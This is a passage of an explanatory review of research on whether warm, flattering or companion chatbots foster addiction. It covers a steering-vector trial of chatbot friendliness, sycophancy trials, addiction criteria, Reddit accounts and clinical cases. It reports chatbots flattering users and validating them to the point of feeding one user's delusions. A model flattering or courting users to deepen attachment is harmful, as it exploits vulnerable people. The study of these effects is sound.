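They also report that rats are more attracted to a cue that leads to food half the time than to one that always does, which could supply the missing assumption in the slot-machine argument. If people respond similarly, an app that only sometimes compliments users might be harder to ignore than one that always does, even though the average reward is lower. This would matter less for chatbots that praise nearly everything.

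### Does the distinction apply without a drug?

The main criticism of extending this theory to chatbots is that they involve no drug. Cocaine acts directly on the dopamine system, whereas a compliment affects it only through ordinary perception, as a good dinner or a joke does. Nobody has shown that repeated compliments cause sensitisation.

Robinson and Berridge devised the theory for drugs, but they now believe that some people can also become sensitised through an activity alone. Their main evidence is brain scans that show unusually strong responses to gambling cues in compulsive gamblers and to food cues in some binge eaters. Such scans can't establish whether the activity changed these people's brains or whether people whose brains already responded strongly were more likely to take it up. The Parkinson's patients are better evidence that dopamine can cause compulsive behaviour, although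 a drug had first altered their dopamine systems.

Some researchers doubt that wanting and liking are so separate. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls's theory of motivation, in which a single goal explains both why an animal works for a reward and the emotion it feels when it gets one.

Liking and wanting are also hard to measure separately in people, who can fake a facial expression and may not know why they want something. *The Role of Impulsivity and Reward Deficiency in "Liking" and "Wanting"* (File, Bőthe and colleagues, 2022) used a questionnaire that asked 749 people in Hungary which of 14 substances and activities, including social media, they had overdone in the past year. For each one, participants imagined themselves about to start and rated how good they would feel (liking) and how much willpower they would need to resist (wanting).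 Wanting was higher in people with more severe, frequent and intense use, but liking was not.

That is what the theory predicts. However, needing a lot of willpower to resist something is close to what people mean by having a problem with it, so the link between the two is partly built into the question. Everyone answered only once, so the survey can't show whether wanting grew in any one person.

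Wadsley and Ihssen (2022), in *The roles of implicit approach motivation and explicit reward*, tried to measure the automatic kind of wanting. Their 411 participants, aged 18 to 30, pressed keys that made a phone showing an app's logo seem to move closer or further away. They had a stronger automatic tendency to approach social media logos than the logos of apps such as Maps and Weather. Participants with a stronger tendency checked social media more often, but their use was not more problematic. Problematic use was associated with conscious urges that participants could report. This fits poorly with the theory, because the automatic reaction is closer to what Robinson and Berridge mean by wanting.

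None of this rules out a split between wanting and liking in chatbot users, but researchers who find one can't assume it has the same cause as drug addiction.

### Controlling how friendly a chatbot is

Kirk and colleagues looked directly for a split between wanting and liking. They released their results in December 2025 and later revised the analysis. They had to vary the chatbot's friendliness in small, reliable steps to see how people's reactions depended on it. Instructing a chatbot to be friendlier is imprecise, and a user can undo the instruction by asking it to act more like a tool.

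They used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, it represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, which a series of layers revises one after another. A steering vector is a list of the same length that researchers add to those numbers at one of the layers:

$$h' = h + \lambda v$$

h is the original list, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. A dose of 0 leaves the model unchanged. A positive dose makes it more relationship-seeking, so it acts like a friend by joking, expressing emotion, sharing things about itself and showing an interest in the relationship. A negative dose makes it cold and formal.

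To find v, Kirk and colleagues had AI models write thousands of test conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained v so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more probable. They compared vectors for different models and layers, and chose one for layer 31 of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, which gave them a good deal of control over friendliness with little loss of coherence.

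In a preliminary study, 297 people judged the chatbot to be steadily more relationship-seeking as the dose rose. The vector was also hard to override. When simulated users asked the chatbot to change its manner halfway through a conversation, the steered model's friendliness moved by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale, compared with about four points for models that had only been told how to behave.

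Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on relationship-seeking. The typical 2025 model scored about the same as the steered model at a dose of 0.28, so commercial chatbots were already on the relationship-seeking side of the scale.

### Four weeks of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults talked with a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a dose (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), a topic (personal matters or UK policy), and a chatbot that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are less reliable than comparisons between doses.

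After each conversation, participants rated how engaging, likeable and helpful the chatbot was, and the researchers used the first two ratings to measure liking. To measure wanting, they relied mainly on how sad people felt each Friday that the week's conversations were over. At the end of the study, they also asked how likely people were to seek companionship, social interaction or emotional support from AI in future.

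The table compares the two friendly doses with the two cold ones, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Outcome | Friendly minus cold, on average | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.40 | The lead shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.22, no clear difference | The difference stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.34 | Fell in every group, and faster at friendlier doses |
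| Sadness that the conversations were over | +6.04 | Rose in every group, and faster at friendlier doses |
| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.83 | Asked only before and after the trial |

People found the friendly chatbot more engaging and missed it more, but did not think it helped them more. Its usefulness is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

The shrinking lead in engagement is consistent with habituation, but only about half of it came from people tiring of the friendly chatbot. Its ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, or about 3 points out of 100 over the month, while the cold chatbot's ratings rose by 0.19 points per session, or nearly 4 points over the month.

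The growth in wanting was also modest. Sadness rose by an average of 1.92 points a week, plus 0.61 points a week for each extra unit of dose. These slopes imply that sadness was already about 5 points higher with the friendly chatbot after the first week and about 7 points higher by the fourth, so most of the difference appeared within the first week.

### More friendliness was not always better

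Kirk and colleagues fitted curves to show how each outcome changed with the chatbot's friendliness. Engagement, likeability, sadness at parting and the intention to seek AI companionship all rose with friendliness at first, peaked at a moderate level and were lower at the highest level. A developer trying to make people fond of a chatbot would therefore do best to make it much less friendly than it could be.

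Wanting and liking diverged over time, but these curves show that they rose and fell together across doses. The versions of the chatbot that people liked most were roughly the ones they were saddest to leave.

The average differences in the table have a weakness like the one in Cheng's experiments, because the researchers deliberately made the comparison chatbot cold. Part of the 6.04-point difference in sadness may reflect how little people minded leaving an unpleasant chatbot. The researchers left the unsteered model out of the main comparison because users could change its manner more easily. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the averages don't measure the gap between a friendly chatbot and an ordinary one, which is more relevant to most users.

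### No lasting effect on well-being

Friendliness made people feel a little better immediately after talking to the chatbot, by 2.89 points out of 100, but the benefit also shrank over the month. By the end, friendliness had made no discernible difference to emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or to social health (loneliness and social connections).

The topic of conversation may have mattered more. In the first version of the analysis, people who discussed personal matters for a month ended it with slightly worse emotional health (0.09 standard deviations) than people who discussed politics. Comparison with the single-session group suggested that the political conversations had done some good, not that the personal ones had done harm.

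Kirk and colleagues see the lack of benefit as a warning sign, because people normally benefit from a relationship they keep investing in. But ten minutes a day for a month seems like little time in which to expect a benefit, and many harmless pastimes wouldn't improve someone's mental health in that time either. As evidence about addiction, the absence of harm matters at least as much as the absence of benefit.

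### Four patterns of liking and wanting

Averages can hide a minority who react differently, so Kirk and colleagues also estimated whether each person's liking and wanting rose or fell over the month. This gave four profiles:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| **Liking rose** | 44.8% | 12.7% |
| **Liking fell** | 23.4% | 19.1% |

The researchers describe the 23.4% of users whose wanting rose while their liking fell as showing signals of dependency. This classification depends only on the direction of each change, so it would include someone whose sadness rose from 10 to 12 out of 100 while their liking fell from 70 to 69. It therefore can't show that nearly a quarter of users were starting to become addicted.

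Some people would also fit the profile by coincidence. The table's figures add up to 68.2% of people whose wanting rose and 42.5% whose liking fell. If the two changes were unrelated, about 29% of people (0.682 × 0.425) would show both. The actual figure was lower, so wanting and liking moved in the same direction more often than chance would produce, and for most people they stayed linked.

The profile may also miss some of the people it is meant to find. Robinson and Berridge's theory doesn't require pleasure to decline, so a person whose liking rose slightly while their wanting rose sharply would fit it well. In this table, that person would be among the 44.8% whom the researchers call engaged.

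A comparison between groups is more informative, because coincidence should affect the friendly and cold chatbots about equally. Kirk and colleagues express it as a number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology that gives how many people must be exposed to something for one more person to be harmed:

$$\text{NNH} = \frac{1}{p_{\text{friendly}} - p_{\text{cold}}}$$

Each p is the share of that chatbot's users who fit the profile. In the revised analysis the number is 23, so the shares differ by 1/23, or about 4 percentage points. For example, 25% of the friendly chatbot's users and 21% of the cold one's might fit the profile.

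The first version of the analysis put the number needed to harm at 20, a difference of 5 percentage points. It also compared people who discussed personal matters with a friendly chatbot, the condition closest to real AI companionship, with people who discussed politics with a cold one. In that comparison the number needed to harm was 12, a difference of about 8 percentage points.

These differences are evidence that friendliness leads some people to want a chatbot more while liking it less. But the word "harm" is misleading here. In medicine the number usually counts events such as strokes or serious side effects, whereas here it counts people whose two sets of ratings moved in opposite directions.

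### Whether sadness is wanting

Each Friday, participants rated the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Sadness at an ending is different from an urge to continue. People can be sad that a holiday is over without craving another, and a compulsive user might not feel sad when closing an app they can soon reopen.

The meaning of the statement also changed during the trial. The conversations were over only until Monday on the first three Fridays, but on the last Friday they were over for good. Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove the rise in sadness, as one would expect if people were reacting to the loss of the chatbot. Such a reaction is a sign of attachment, but it doesn't show that wanting had grown week after week.

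This also weakens the profiles. Each person had at most four weekly ratings of sadness, so a jump in the last one could turn a flat trend into a rising one. Anyone who had also got slightly bored would then count as showing signals of dependency.

Another question, whether people wished they could talk to the chatbot about problems between sessions, came closer to measuring wanting. The researchers measured reliance by combining this question with one about using the chatbot's information or advice. Friendly versions of the chatbot raised reliance by only 2.71 points. Discussing personal matters instead of politics raised it by 8.61 points, about three times as much.

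These objections apply less to the intention to seek AI companionship, because the researchers asked about it before the trial and took those answers into account. Friendliness had no clear effect on this intention in the single-session study, which suggests that repeated contact was necessary. But people may simply have discovered that they enjoyed this sort of conversation, just as someone who takes a month of tennis lessons may plan to play more tennis.

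In the first version of the analysis, people who began with poorer social health found the chatbots less engaging but expressed more interest in future AI companionship. That looks like wanting without liking, but the friendly, personal conversations did not affect them noticeably more than they affected other people. They may have been more interested because they had fewer alternatives. The choice rule described earlier would predict this without any change in how rewarding they found the chatbot.

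### Saying goodbye

To avoid relying only on ratings, Kirk and colleagues gave participants a choice at the end. They told them that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. About 44% said goodbye. Their sadness ratings averaged 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left immediately, so the choice seems to reflect attachment to some extent.

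But when the researchers averaged over doses, friendly and cold chatbots did not clearly differ in how many people said goodbye to them. The rate was highest for the moderately friendly version, as with the other measures, but it was also raised for the coldest version. Kirk and colleagues suggest that people were curious to see how such a formal system would respond. Among those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

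This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the result. If people can reach the goodbye screen out of curiosity, saying goodbye is an uncertain sign of attachment at the friendly doses too.

People were more likely to say goodbye after a month of conversations than after one session (43.9% vs. 28.0%). Attachment may explain the difference, but so might politeness, since most people would feel ruder leaving without a word after 20 conversations than after one.

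### No one was free to return

The trial did not measure whether rewarding replies bring people back, which is the premise that matters most for addiction. Participants were scheduled for a session every weekday, earned £12 an hour with bonuses for completing each week, and could miss only one session a week. They could not open the chatbot at midnight or carry on for three hours. Attendance is therefore a poor measure of how much they wanted to use it. People dropped out at similar rates whichever version they had.

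The researchers collected weekly data on what they called return likelihood, which they plan to report separately. Participants discussed with the chatbot whether they would continue with the study. This was one of a set of tasks about the chatbot's influence, which also included attempts to persuade people to give to charity. The results may show whether a friendly chatbot is better at persuading people to stay, rather than whether they would come back unprompted.

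The trial can't isolate the effect of praise either, because the vector changed humour, self-disclosure, claims of personal experience and much else at once. It also raised the model's sycophancy score on a standard test, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5, though the trial used a somewhat narrower range of doses. Participants with friendlier chatbots probably got more agreement as well as more warmth, and any of these differences might have caused the attachment.

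### Why two long trials disagree

In the three-week trial of sycophantic AI by Ibrahim and colleagues, participants felt slightly more understood over time, whereas Kirk's participants felt less understood, by about 1.7 points out of 100 each week. If people keep feeling understood, they may return because the chatbot still gives them what they came for, and we need not assume that they still want to use it after they have stopped liking it.

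One possible explanation is that the trials varied different chatbot behaviours. Ibrahim's sycophantic chatbot affirmed people's views on a new dilemma in each session, so it always had something new to support. Kirk's friendly chatbot talked about itself and claimed experiences it could not have had, which people may have found more tiresome or harder to believe over time.

That can't be the main reason, because the direction of the change did not depend on the type of chatbot. In Kirk's trial, participants came to feel less understood even with the cold versions, and in Ibrahim's they came to feel more understood even with the neutral one. The friendly manner may explain why the decline was steeper at higher doses, but something that all the participants in each trial had in common must explain most of the disagreement between the two trials.

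The topics may well explain why Ibrahim's and Kirk's results differ. Everyone in Ibrahim's trial asked for advice about personal matters. Half of Kirk's participants discussed policy with a chatbot that always argued for the proposal, which it could do without learning much about them.

The questions also differed. Ibrahim and colleagues asked after every session, when a good conversation was still fresh. Kirk and colleagues asked once a week and combined answers about whether people felt connected to the AI, felt that it really understood them, and felt that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings. Someone could leave each conversation feeling well understood while becoming more doubtful that the chatbot was aware of anything.

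The software may also have contributed. Ibrahim's chatbots ran on GPT-4o and Kirk's on Llama-3.1-70B, and a model that gives more varied or perceptive replies may take longer to become predictable. Kirk's participants also had more time to notice repetition, because they had 20 conversations while Ibrahim's had 12. Memory is a less likely explanation, since none of Ibrahim's chatbots remembered earlier sessions, and in Kirk's trial memory made no difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the chatbot.

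Dropout could have produced some of the rise in Ibrahim's trial. About 16% of those assigned to a chatbot did not complete every session, and if the people who felt least understood left, the average among the rest would go up. The trial's statistical methods correct for part of this problem but can't eliminate it.

In both trials, people felt more understood by the warmer or more affirming chatbot throughout, and the good mood after each session did not grow over time. In Ibrahim's trial, the greater inclination to consult the sycophantic chatbot also appeared early and persisted, as did most of the difference in sadness in Kirk's. We would expect this pattern if people simply liked the chatbot, whereas addiction of the kind Robinson and Berridge describe should strengthen with repeated use.

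Kirk and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check whether the people who discussed personal matters with a moderately friendly chatbot also came to feel less understood. If they did not, the choice of topics would explain much of the disagreement. Otherwise, it would become more likely that the differences in questions and models explain it.

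## When repeated use counts as addiction

Participants in both long trials used their chatbots on a schedule, so they had little chance to lose control of their use. Whether some people do lose control in ordinary life depends partly on the definition, and psychologists disagree about how strict it should be.

### Two standards

Many researchers, including Shen and colleagues, use six components that the psychologist Mark Griffiths identified in behavioural addictions:

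- **Salience:** the activity dominates the person's thoughts and behaviour.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to change how they feel.
- **Tolerance:** the person needs more of it to get the same effect.
- **Withdrawal:** the person feels bad when they stop or cut down.
- **Conflict:** the activity interferes with the rest of their life.
- **Relapse:** the person tries to cut down and fails.

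Griffiths counts an activity as an addiction only if all six components of his model are present. Salience, mood modification and tolerance can also describe a harmless enthusiasm. Someone who has just taken up running may think about it at work, run to cheer up and need longer runs to get the same effect. A researcher who treats two or three components as a sign of addiction will therefore classify many harmless enthusiasts as addicted.

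Daniel Kardefelt-Winther and colleagues proposed a stricter standard in the journal *Addiction* in 2017. Their aim, according to Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, was to stop scientists from mistaking ordinary habits for clinical disorders. They require significant harm or distress that impairs the person's functioning, and the behaviour must persist over a significant period. They also rule out a behaviour if:

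- another disorder, such as depression, explains it better;
- the person has willingly chosen a risky activity, as an elite athlete does;
- it takes up a great deal of time but causes no significant impairment or distress;
- the person is using it as a way of coping.

The exclusion for coping matters most here, because people who go to a chatbot for comfort are nearly always coping with something.

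Neither of the main diagnostic manuals lists a chatbot disorder. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026) explains that the American manual, DSM-5-TR, recognises gambling disorder and describes internet gaming disorder as a condition needing more study. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 includes both gambling disorder and gaming disorder.

The two manuals also define gaming disorder differently. The American proposal lists nine criteria and requires five within 12 months. A player could meet five through preoccupation, withdrawal, tolerance, escapism and lying about how much they play, without having lost control. ICD-11 instead requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities, and continuation despite negative consequences. Anyone adding chatbot addiction to a manual would have to choose between these approaches, and the choice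 would greatly affect how many people qualified for a diagnosis.

### Three people who use a chatbot for three hours a day

Suppose a retired teacher is writing a fantasy saga with a chatbot. She plans the next chapter on her walks, and her writing sessions have gradually grown longer, but she closes the laptop happily when friends visit.

A widower has talked to a chatbot every evening since his wife died. He feels less lonely afterwards and misses it when his internet connection fails. He still has lunch with his daughter every Sunday.

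A student talks to an AI companion in bed until three in the morning. She has slept badly and missed morning classes for a year. She has deleted the app five times, but each time she felt wretched and reinstalled it within days.

| | Teacher | Widower | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | Yes | To some extent | Yes |
| Mood modification | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tolerance | Possibly | No | Yes, her sessions keep getting longer |
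| Withdrawal | No | Mild | Yes |
| Conflict | No | No | Yes |
| Relapse | No | No | Yes |
| Addicted by the six components? | No | No | Yes |
| Addicted by the 2017 standard? | No | No | It depends why she uses it |

All three spend the same amount of time with a chatbot, so hours of use can't distinguish them. The two standards agree about the teacher and the widower. The widower is emotionally dependent on the chatbot, but his dependence seems to help him and he has not lost control.

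They may disagree about the student. If she started using the companion because she was depressed or lonely, the 2017 standard could exclude her, even though she is failing her course and can't stop. This seems odd, since a man who began drinking to cope with grief can become an alcoholic. A defender of the exclusion could reply that it points to the right treatment. If depression keeps her up at night, treating it may end the habit, whereas taking away the app would leave her depressed and without company.

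That reply works only while the original reason still applies. If her depression lifted and she still couldn't stop, coping would no longer explain her behaviour. This can't be established from a questionnaire she fills in once, and may not be clear from a single interview either. Armstrong's patient, who kept asking ChatGPT for reassurance, is also hard to classify, because her anxiety disorder may explain the asking better than an addiction would.

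### What people who call themselves addicted describe

Some people's accounts resemble the student's. Shen and colleagues collected many of them for their study of Reddit entries. They presented the study at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction, according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026).

The researchers first searched for forums where people discussed addictive chatbot use. A language model then ranked posts by relevance, and a researcher checked the results by hand. Three coders labelled the resulting 794 posts and comments and kept 334 for the study. At first the coders' agreement was only moderate (a kappa of 0.69), mostly because they differed over entries from people who discussed chatbot addiction without saying they had it. After the team excluded those entries, agreement rose to 0.78.

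The researchers found three types of addiction:

| Type | Entries | What the person does | What draws them in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escapist Roleplay | 125 | Becomes immersed in fictional worlds, often with several characters | Escape from real life, contact with fictional characters or celebrities |
| Pseudosocial Companion | 86 | Becomes attached to a chatbot as if it were a real person | Intimacy, free therapy, an outlet that can't be hurt |
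| Epistemic Rabbit Hole | 13 | Compulsively asks open-ended questions | Information |

The other 110 entries had no clear type. Praise and empathy belong mainly to the Pseudosocial Companion type. One user fell for a "clingy girlfriend" character who said nice things and, unlike a former partner, seemed to focus on the user. Another credited a "comfort bot" with being understanding during an illness and encouraging them to see a doctor, which shows that the same kindness can both help someone and make the chatbot harder to give up.

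Loneliness came up in 23 entries and agreeable replies in 13. That doesn't prove loneliness was the more important cause, since people may notice that they are lonely more easily than they notice that a chatbot agrees with them too readily.

The study is more useful as evidence about symptoms. Of the 334 entries, 197 mentioned at least one:

| Symptom | Entries | Share of the 197 |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 109 | 55% |
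| Conflict | 63 | 32% |
| Relapse | 45 | 23% |
| Withdrawal | 38 | 19% |
| Mood modification | 28 | 14% |

The contented teacher also has the most common symptom, salience. Conflict and relapse are better evidence of addiction, but even among these self-described addicts, only 19% of all entries described conflict and 13% described relapse. These shares may be too low, because someone writing a short post has no reason to go through a list of symptoms as a clinician would.

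The researchers' list of symptoms does not include tolerance, which here would mean needing more and more compliments to get the same lift. If users had developed tolerance, some would probably have mentioned it, though they may not have noticed it or may have described it as spending more time. Judging by these posts, the comparison with drugs is incomplete.

One user nearly met the full set of criteria for addiction. This person kept deleting the app and downloading it again, no longer enjoyed old hobbies, felt chest pain when doing anything else and found relief only in the chats. Judging from the posts, some people probably do lose control of their chatbot use, although no clinician examined any of the users.

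### Two clinical cases

Clinicians have examined a few patients. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) describes a 30-year-old software developer with no psychiatric history. She was caring for an often-ill toddler, preparing to return to a demanding job and feeling neglected by her husband. About a year before she came for treatment, she began discussing her marriage with a chatbot, which she found consistently empathetic and validating.

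Her use grew from occasional conversations to several hours a day, often late at night. She spoke less to her husband, withdrew from other people and slept badly. The chatbot's replies matched what she longed to hear from him so closely that she came to believe he was secretly writing them. Later she thought the chatbot knew her thoughts before she typed them. She recovered over several weeks with antipsychotic medication, more sleep, psychotherapy and less chatbot use.

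Treuer and Incze discuss the case within a framework of behavioural addiction, and it shows escalating use, mood modification and serious conflict with the rest of her life. But they do not report that she tried to stop and failed, and at first she didn't consider her use a problem. The case is therefore better evidence that heavy, emotionally important use can accompany severe harm than of addiction.

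The case also doesn't show whether chatbot use led to the woman's illness or the illness led to the chatbot use, as Treuer and Incze acknowledge. People in the early stages of psychosis may seek out a chatbot because they are already withdrawing from others. Lack of sleep could also have contributed to her illness, whether or not the chatbot was what kept her awake.

Another patient in Vasiliu's review, a 50-year-old man with a history of depression, created five virtual lovers on ChatGPT, all based on a celebrity he admired. He spent about two hours a day with them, and his sleep and work suffered. He and his psychiatrist agreed to replace the lovers with two sisterly characters and avoid romantic themes. He improved gradually over the next ten days.

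This patient suffered harm, but he was able to change his behaviour fairly quickly once he had a plan. He kept using chatbots as he improved, and his new characters were still caring. In his case the problem may have been the romantic obsession, and kindness from a chatbot may have helped him recover.

### Withdrawal or grief

When a company changes or withdraws a chatbot, some users are very upset. In February 2023 Replika, a companion app, removed its erotic role play. Characters that had flirted back now answered "let's change the subject", according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model many users found warm, with GPT-5. After protests, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

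*Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a Harvard study in which Julian De Freitas and colleagues analysed 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after a change to Replika and the launch of GPT-5. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% among Replika users and from 20% to 33% among ChatGPT users. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Among posts expressing this kind of loss, about 20% on the Replika forum and 15% on the ChatGPT forum also mentioned mental health, with phrases such as "can't cope".

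Vasiliu thinks the grief and anger after Replika's update resemble withdrawal and therefore hint at addiction. De Freitas describes them as reactions to losing a relationship, and says that attachment to an AI is not a problem in itself. The same posts can support either interpretation, so it helps to ask what we would expect to see if each were true.

Withdrawal should follow when people can no longer get something, but after both updates users could still chat for as long as they liked. They had lost a particular character. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* draws on research showing that people judge whether someone is still the same person by deep traits such as morality, personality and memory. A companion that suddenly refuses affection can therefore seem to have been replaced by a stranger, which favours grief over withdrawal as an explanation for users' distress.

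A supporter of the withdrawal reading could object that users can keep access to a chatbot but lose the reward. A coffee drinker who unknowingly switches to decaf may get a headache despite drinking as many cups as before. If the reward was the chatbot's warmth, a colder model might cause withdrawal in the same way.

Switching people to another equally warm chatbot could help distinguish withdrawal from grief. The switch should relieve withdrawal quickly, just as a different brand of coffee would relieve caffeine withdrawal, but it should do little for someone who misses one particular companion. A temporary break could also help, because a person in withdrawal should feel bad after a few days even if they know they can return to the chatbot, while a grieving person reacts to losing it permanently. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, sadness rose mainly in the week when the conversations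 ended for good, which looks more like grief.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than the others, and the difference remained two weeks after they started using AI again. They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising, partly because they asked other people for help with tasks they would normally have given to AI.

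The experiment makes widespread withdrawal among ordinary users less likely, because a two-week break would probably have left participants lonelier if most users depended on chatbots for company. But 84.4% of the participants used AI mainly for productivity, and anyone who dreaded being without a chatbot could have declined to take part, so the experiment provides little evidence about people who have an AI partner.

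Grief fits the reactions to the two updates better than withdrawal does. The 38 Reddit entries in which people felt bad when they could not use a chatbot are more direct evidence of withdrawal. Grief can still be serious, and De Freitas worries that attachment leaves users vulnerable to emotional harm whenever a company changes its product. Companies therefore have reason to handle updates carefully even if no one is addicted.

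The Harvard figures are also limited because they come from classifying the words in posts, not from assessing the writers' mental health, and because people who post on such forums are probably more devoted than most users.

### The case against calling it addiction

In a 2025 critique of "ChatGPT addiction" in *Addictive Behaviors*, Víctor Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues argued that researchers had applied criteria for substance addiction to intensive use of a new technology and called the result an addiction without good evidence that people were suffering or failing to function. Earlier technologies had caused similar alarm. In their view, the label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of a useful tool.

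Shen and colleagues present their Reddit study partly as an answer to this critique, and it does show that some people describe lost schoolwork, neglected relationships and repeated failures to quit. But these harms aren't enough to show that they have a distinct disorder. A person might be unable to put down a chatbot for the same reasons they once couldn't put down a novel or a game. Of the Reddit users who took part in escapist role play, 22 had a history of maladaptive daydreaming (fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life), and some had begun daydreaming this way before they used a chatbot.

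Dolan reports that Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of chatbots and robots, comparing what researchers had measured with the labels they had used. They concluded that the studies showed neither a distinct behavioural addiction nor attachment in the strict psychological sense.

In that sense, a person who is attached to someone wants to stay close to them, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore the world, and suffers when they are apart. A person who merely enjoys a chatbot's company, or talks to it as if it were human, may not do all of these things. Many studies have measured something weaker and called it attachment.

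The review's failure to show that addiction exists does not rule it out, and 12 studies are few for a range from animal-like care robots to ChatGPT. The researchers lost their original search records and had to reconstruct the selection of studies, which they do not claim is complete. The review covers work up to 2025, so it leaves out the 2026 case of the software developer.

A larger review, *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), supports the complaint about labels. It examined 37 studies of problematic AI use. One treated dependence as a form of addiction, while another defined it as something milder. A third was presented as a study of reliance but was really about emotional bonding. More than half the studies used students, 17 came from China, and almost all were surveys, mostly conducted at a single point in time.

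This inconsistency makes prevalence estimates nearly meaningless. Vasiliu cites a study that found AI dependence in 17% of Chinese adolescents, rising to 24% after a semester, and another that found addictive patterns in 33% of 248 Zimbabwean undergraduates. In the Zimbabwean study, 66% said they had tried and failed to use AI less, so the addiction rate would double if that alone counted as addiction. Many of these students were presumably using AI for coursework, which has little to do with praise or empathy.

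Even careful authors struggle to use these terms consistently. Vasiliu defines dependence as reliance that need not involve loss of control or clear impairment, but then ranks it above problematic use, which Vasiliu defines as involving impairment or distress. The widower would count as dependent under the definition but not under the ranking.

The critics are therefore right that there is no good basis for a new diagnosis or for saying what share of users are addicted. They are less convincing if they mean that nobody has a serious problem. A clinician can help someone who stays up all night with a chatbot and can't stop, whatever the problem is called.

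### Loneliness and low self-esteem as causes

Many critics offer a rival explanation, compensatory internet use theory, from Kardefelt-Winther, who later proposed the stricter standard for addiction. According to the theory, people overuse technology because something is missing from their lives offline. A lonely person goes online for company and an anxious one for a safer way to talk. Their use may cause problems, but it results mainly from their circumstances, not the technology.

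Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, applied the theory in a survey of 563 chatbot users. Users with lower self-esteem reported more problematic use. Social anxiety, a desire to escape from reality, and flow (the enjoyable state of being absorbed in an activity) statistically explained part of the link. Yao and colleagues added flow because the original theory, which focuses on compensation, neglected positive experiences.

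The two explanations are closer than the debate suggests, because relief from loneliness is itself a reward. In the choice rule used earlier, the reward account attributes frequent use to a high V (the value of a session), and the compensatory account attributes it to a low c (the value of the alternatives). The rule depends only on V − c, so we can't tell which is responsible from how often someone visits.

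Explanations of addictive chatbot use differ in their predictions about who will be affected. If unmet needs are the main cause, isolated people should use chatbots for company much more than others do. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this by surveying 1,131 American users of Character.AI and analysing 464,687 messages donated by 237 of them. The paper appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* on 4 August 2026, according to SmarterArticles' *Social Junk Food* (2026).

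People with fewer close friends and relatives did not use the chatbot more intensively overall, but they were more likely to say that companionship was their main reason for using it, and they were more willing to confide in it. The compensatory account predicts both links, but they were weak. Network size, age, gender and the other background characteristics together explained only about 3% of the differences between users in either companionship use or willingness to confide.

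The study's results on well-being attracted more attention. People who used Character.AI mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. The gap was larger among those who confided more in the chatbot or used it more intensively. Yet across all users, more intensive use went with higher well-being, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that heavy use is generally harmful.

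A correlation like this does not show that confiding in a chatbot makes people unhappy. Suppose only lonely people use chatbots for company, and that doing so raises their rating of their lives from 4 out of 10 to 5. If everyone else rates their lives 7, the chatbot users will still score two points lower. A breakup could also make someone both unhappy and more inclined to confide in a chatbot.

The measure of well-being adds to the difficulty because three of its six areas were loneliness, social support and a sense of belonging, on which people with few friends usually score lower. The correlation does show that people who confide in AI companions are not doing well on average, so any comfort they get has not been enough to raise their well-being to the level of other people's.

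*Living with AI Companions* (2026), a follow-up by the same team, is better suited to examining the order of events because it surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. After accounting for earlier well-being, the researchers found no direct link between initial use and later well-being, but they did find a small indirect one. People who used chatbots more intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later, and more intensive use at that point was associated with slightly lower well-being. By this route, one standard deviation more initial use was associated with only 0.03 standard deviations lower well-being.

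Spending less time with other people in person accounted for much of the link between continued use and lower well-being. But the researchers measured chatbot use, time with others and well-being in the same follow-up survey, so some participants might have turned to the chatbot because they had lost friends during the year. Nearly two-thirds of the original participants were also missing from the follow-up.

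The follow-up gives mixed support to the reward account. People who initially used chatbots mainly for companionship used them more intensively a year later, as one would expect if companionship is rewarding. However, they were no more likely than others to still be using them, and 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI. People who confided more at the start did not go on to use chatbots more intensively, although they should have if sympathetic replies to confessions were a powerful reward. But the study did not measure how kindly the chatbot replied.

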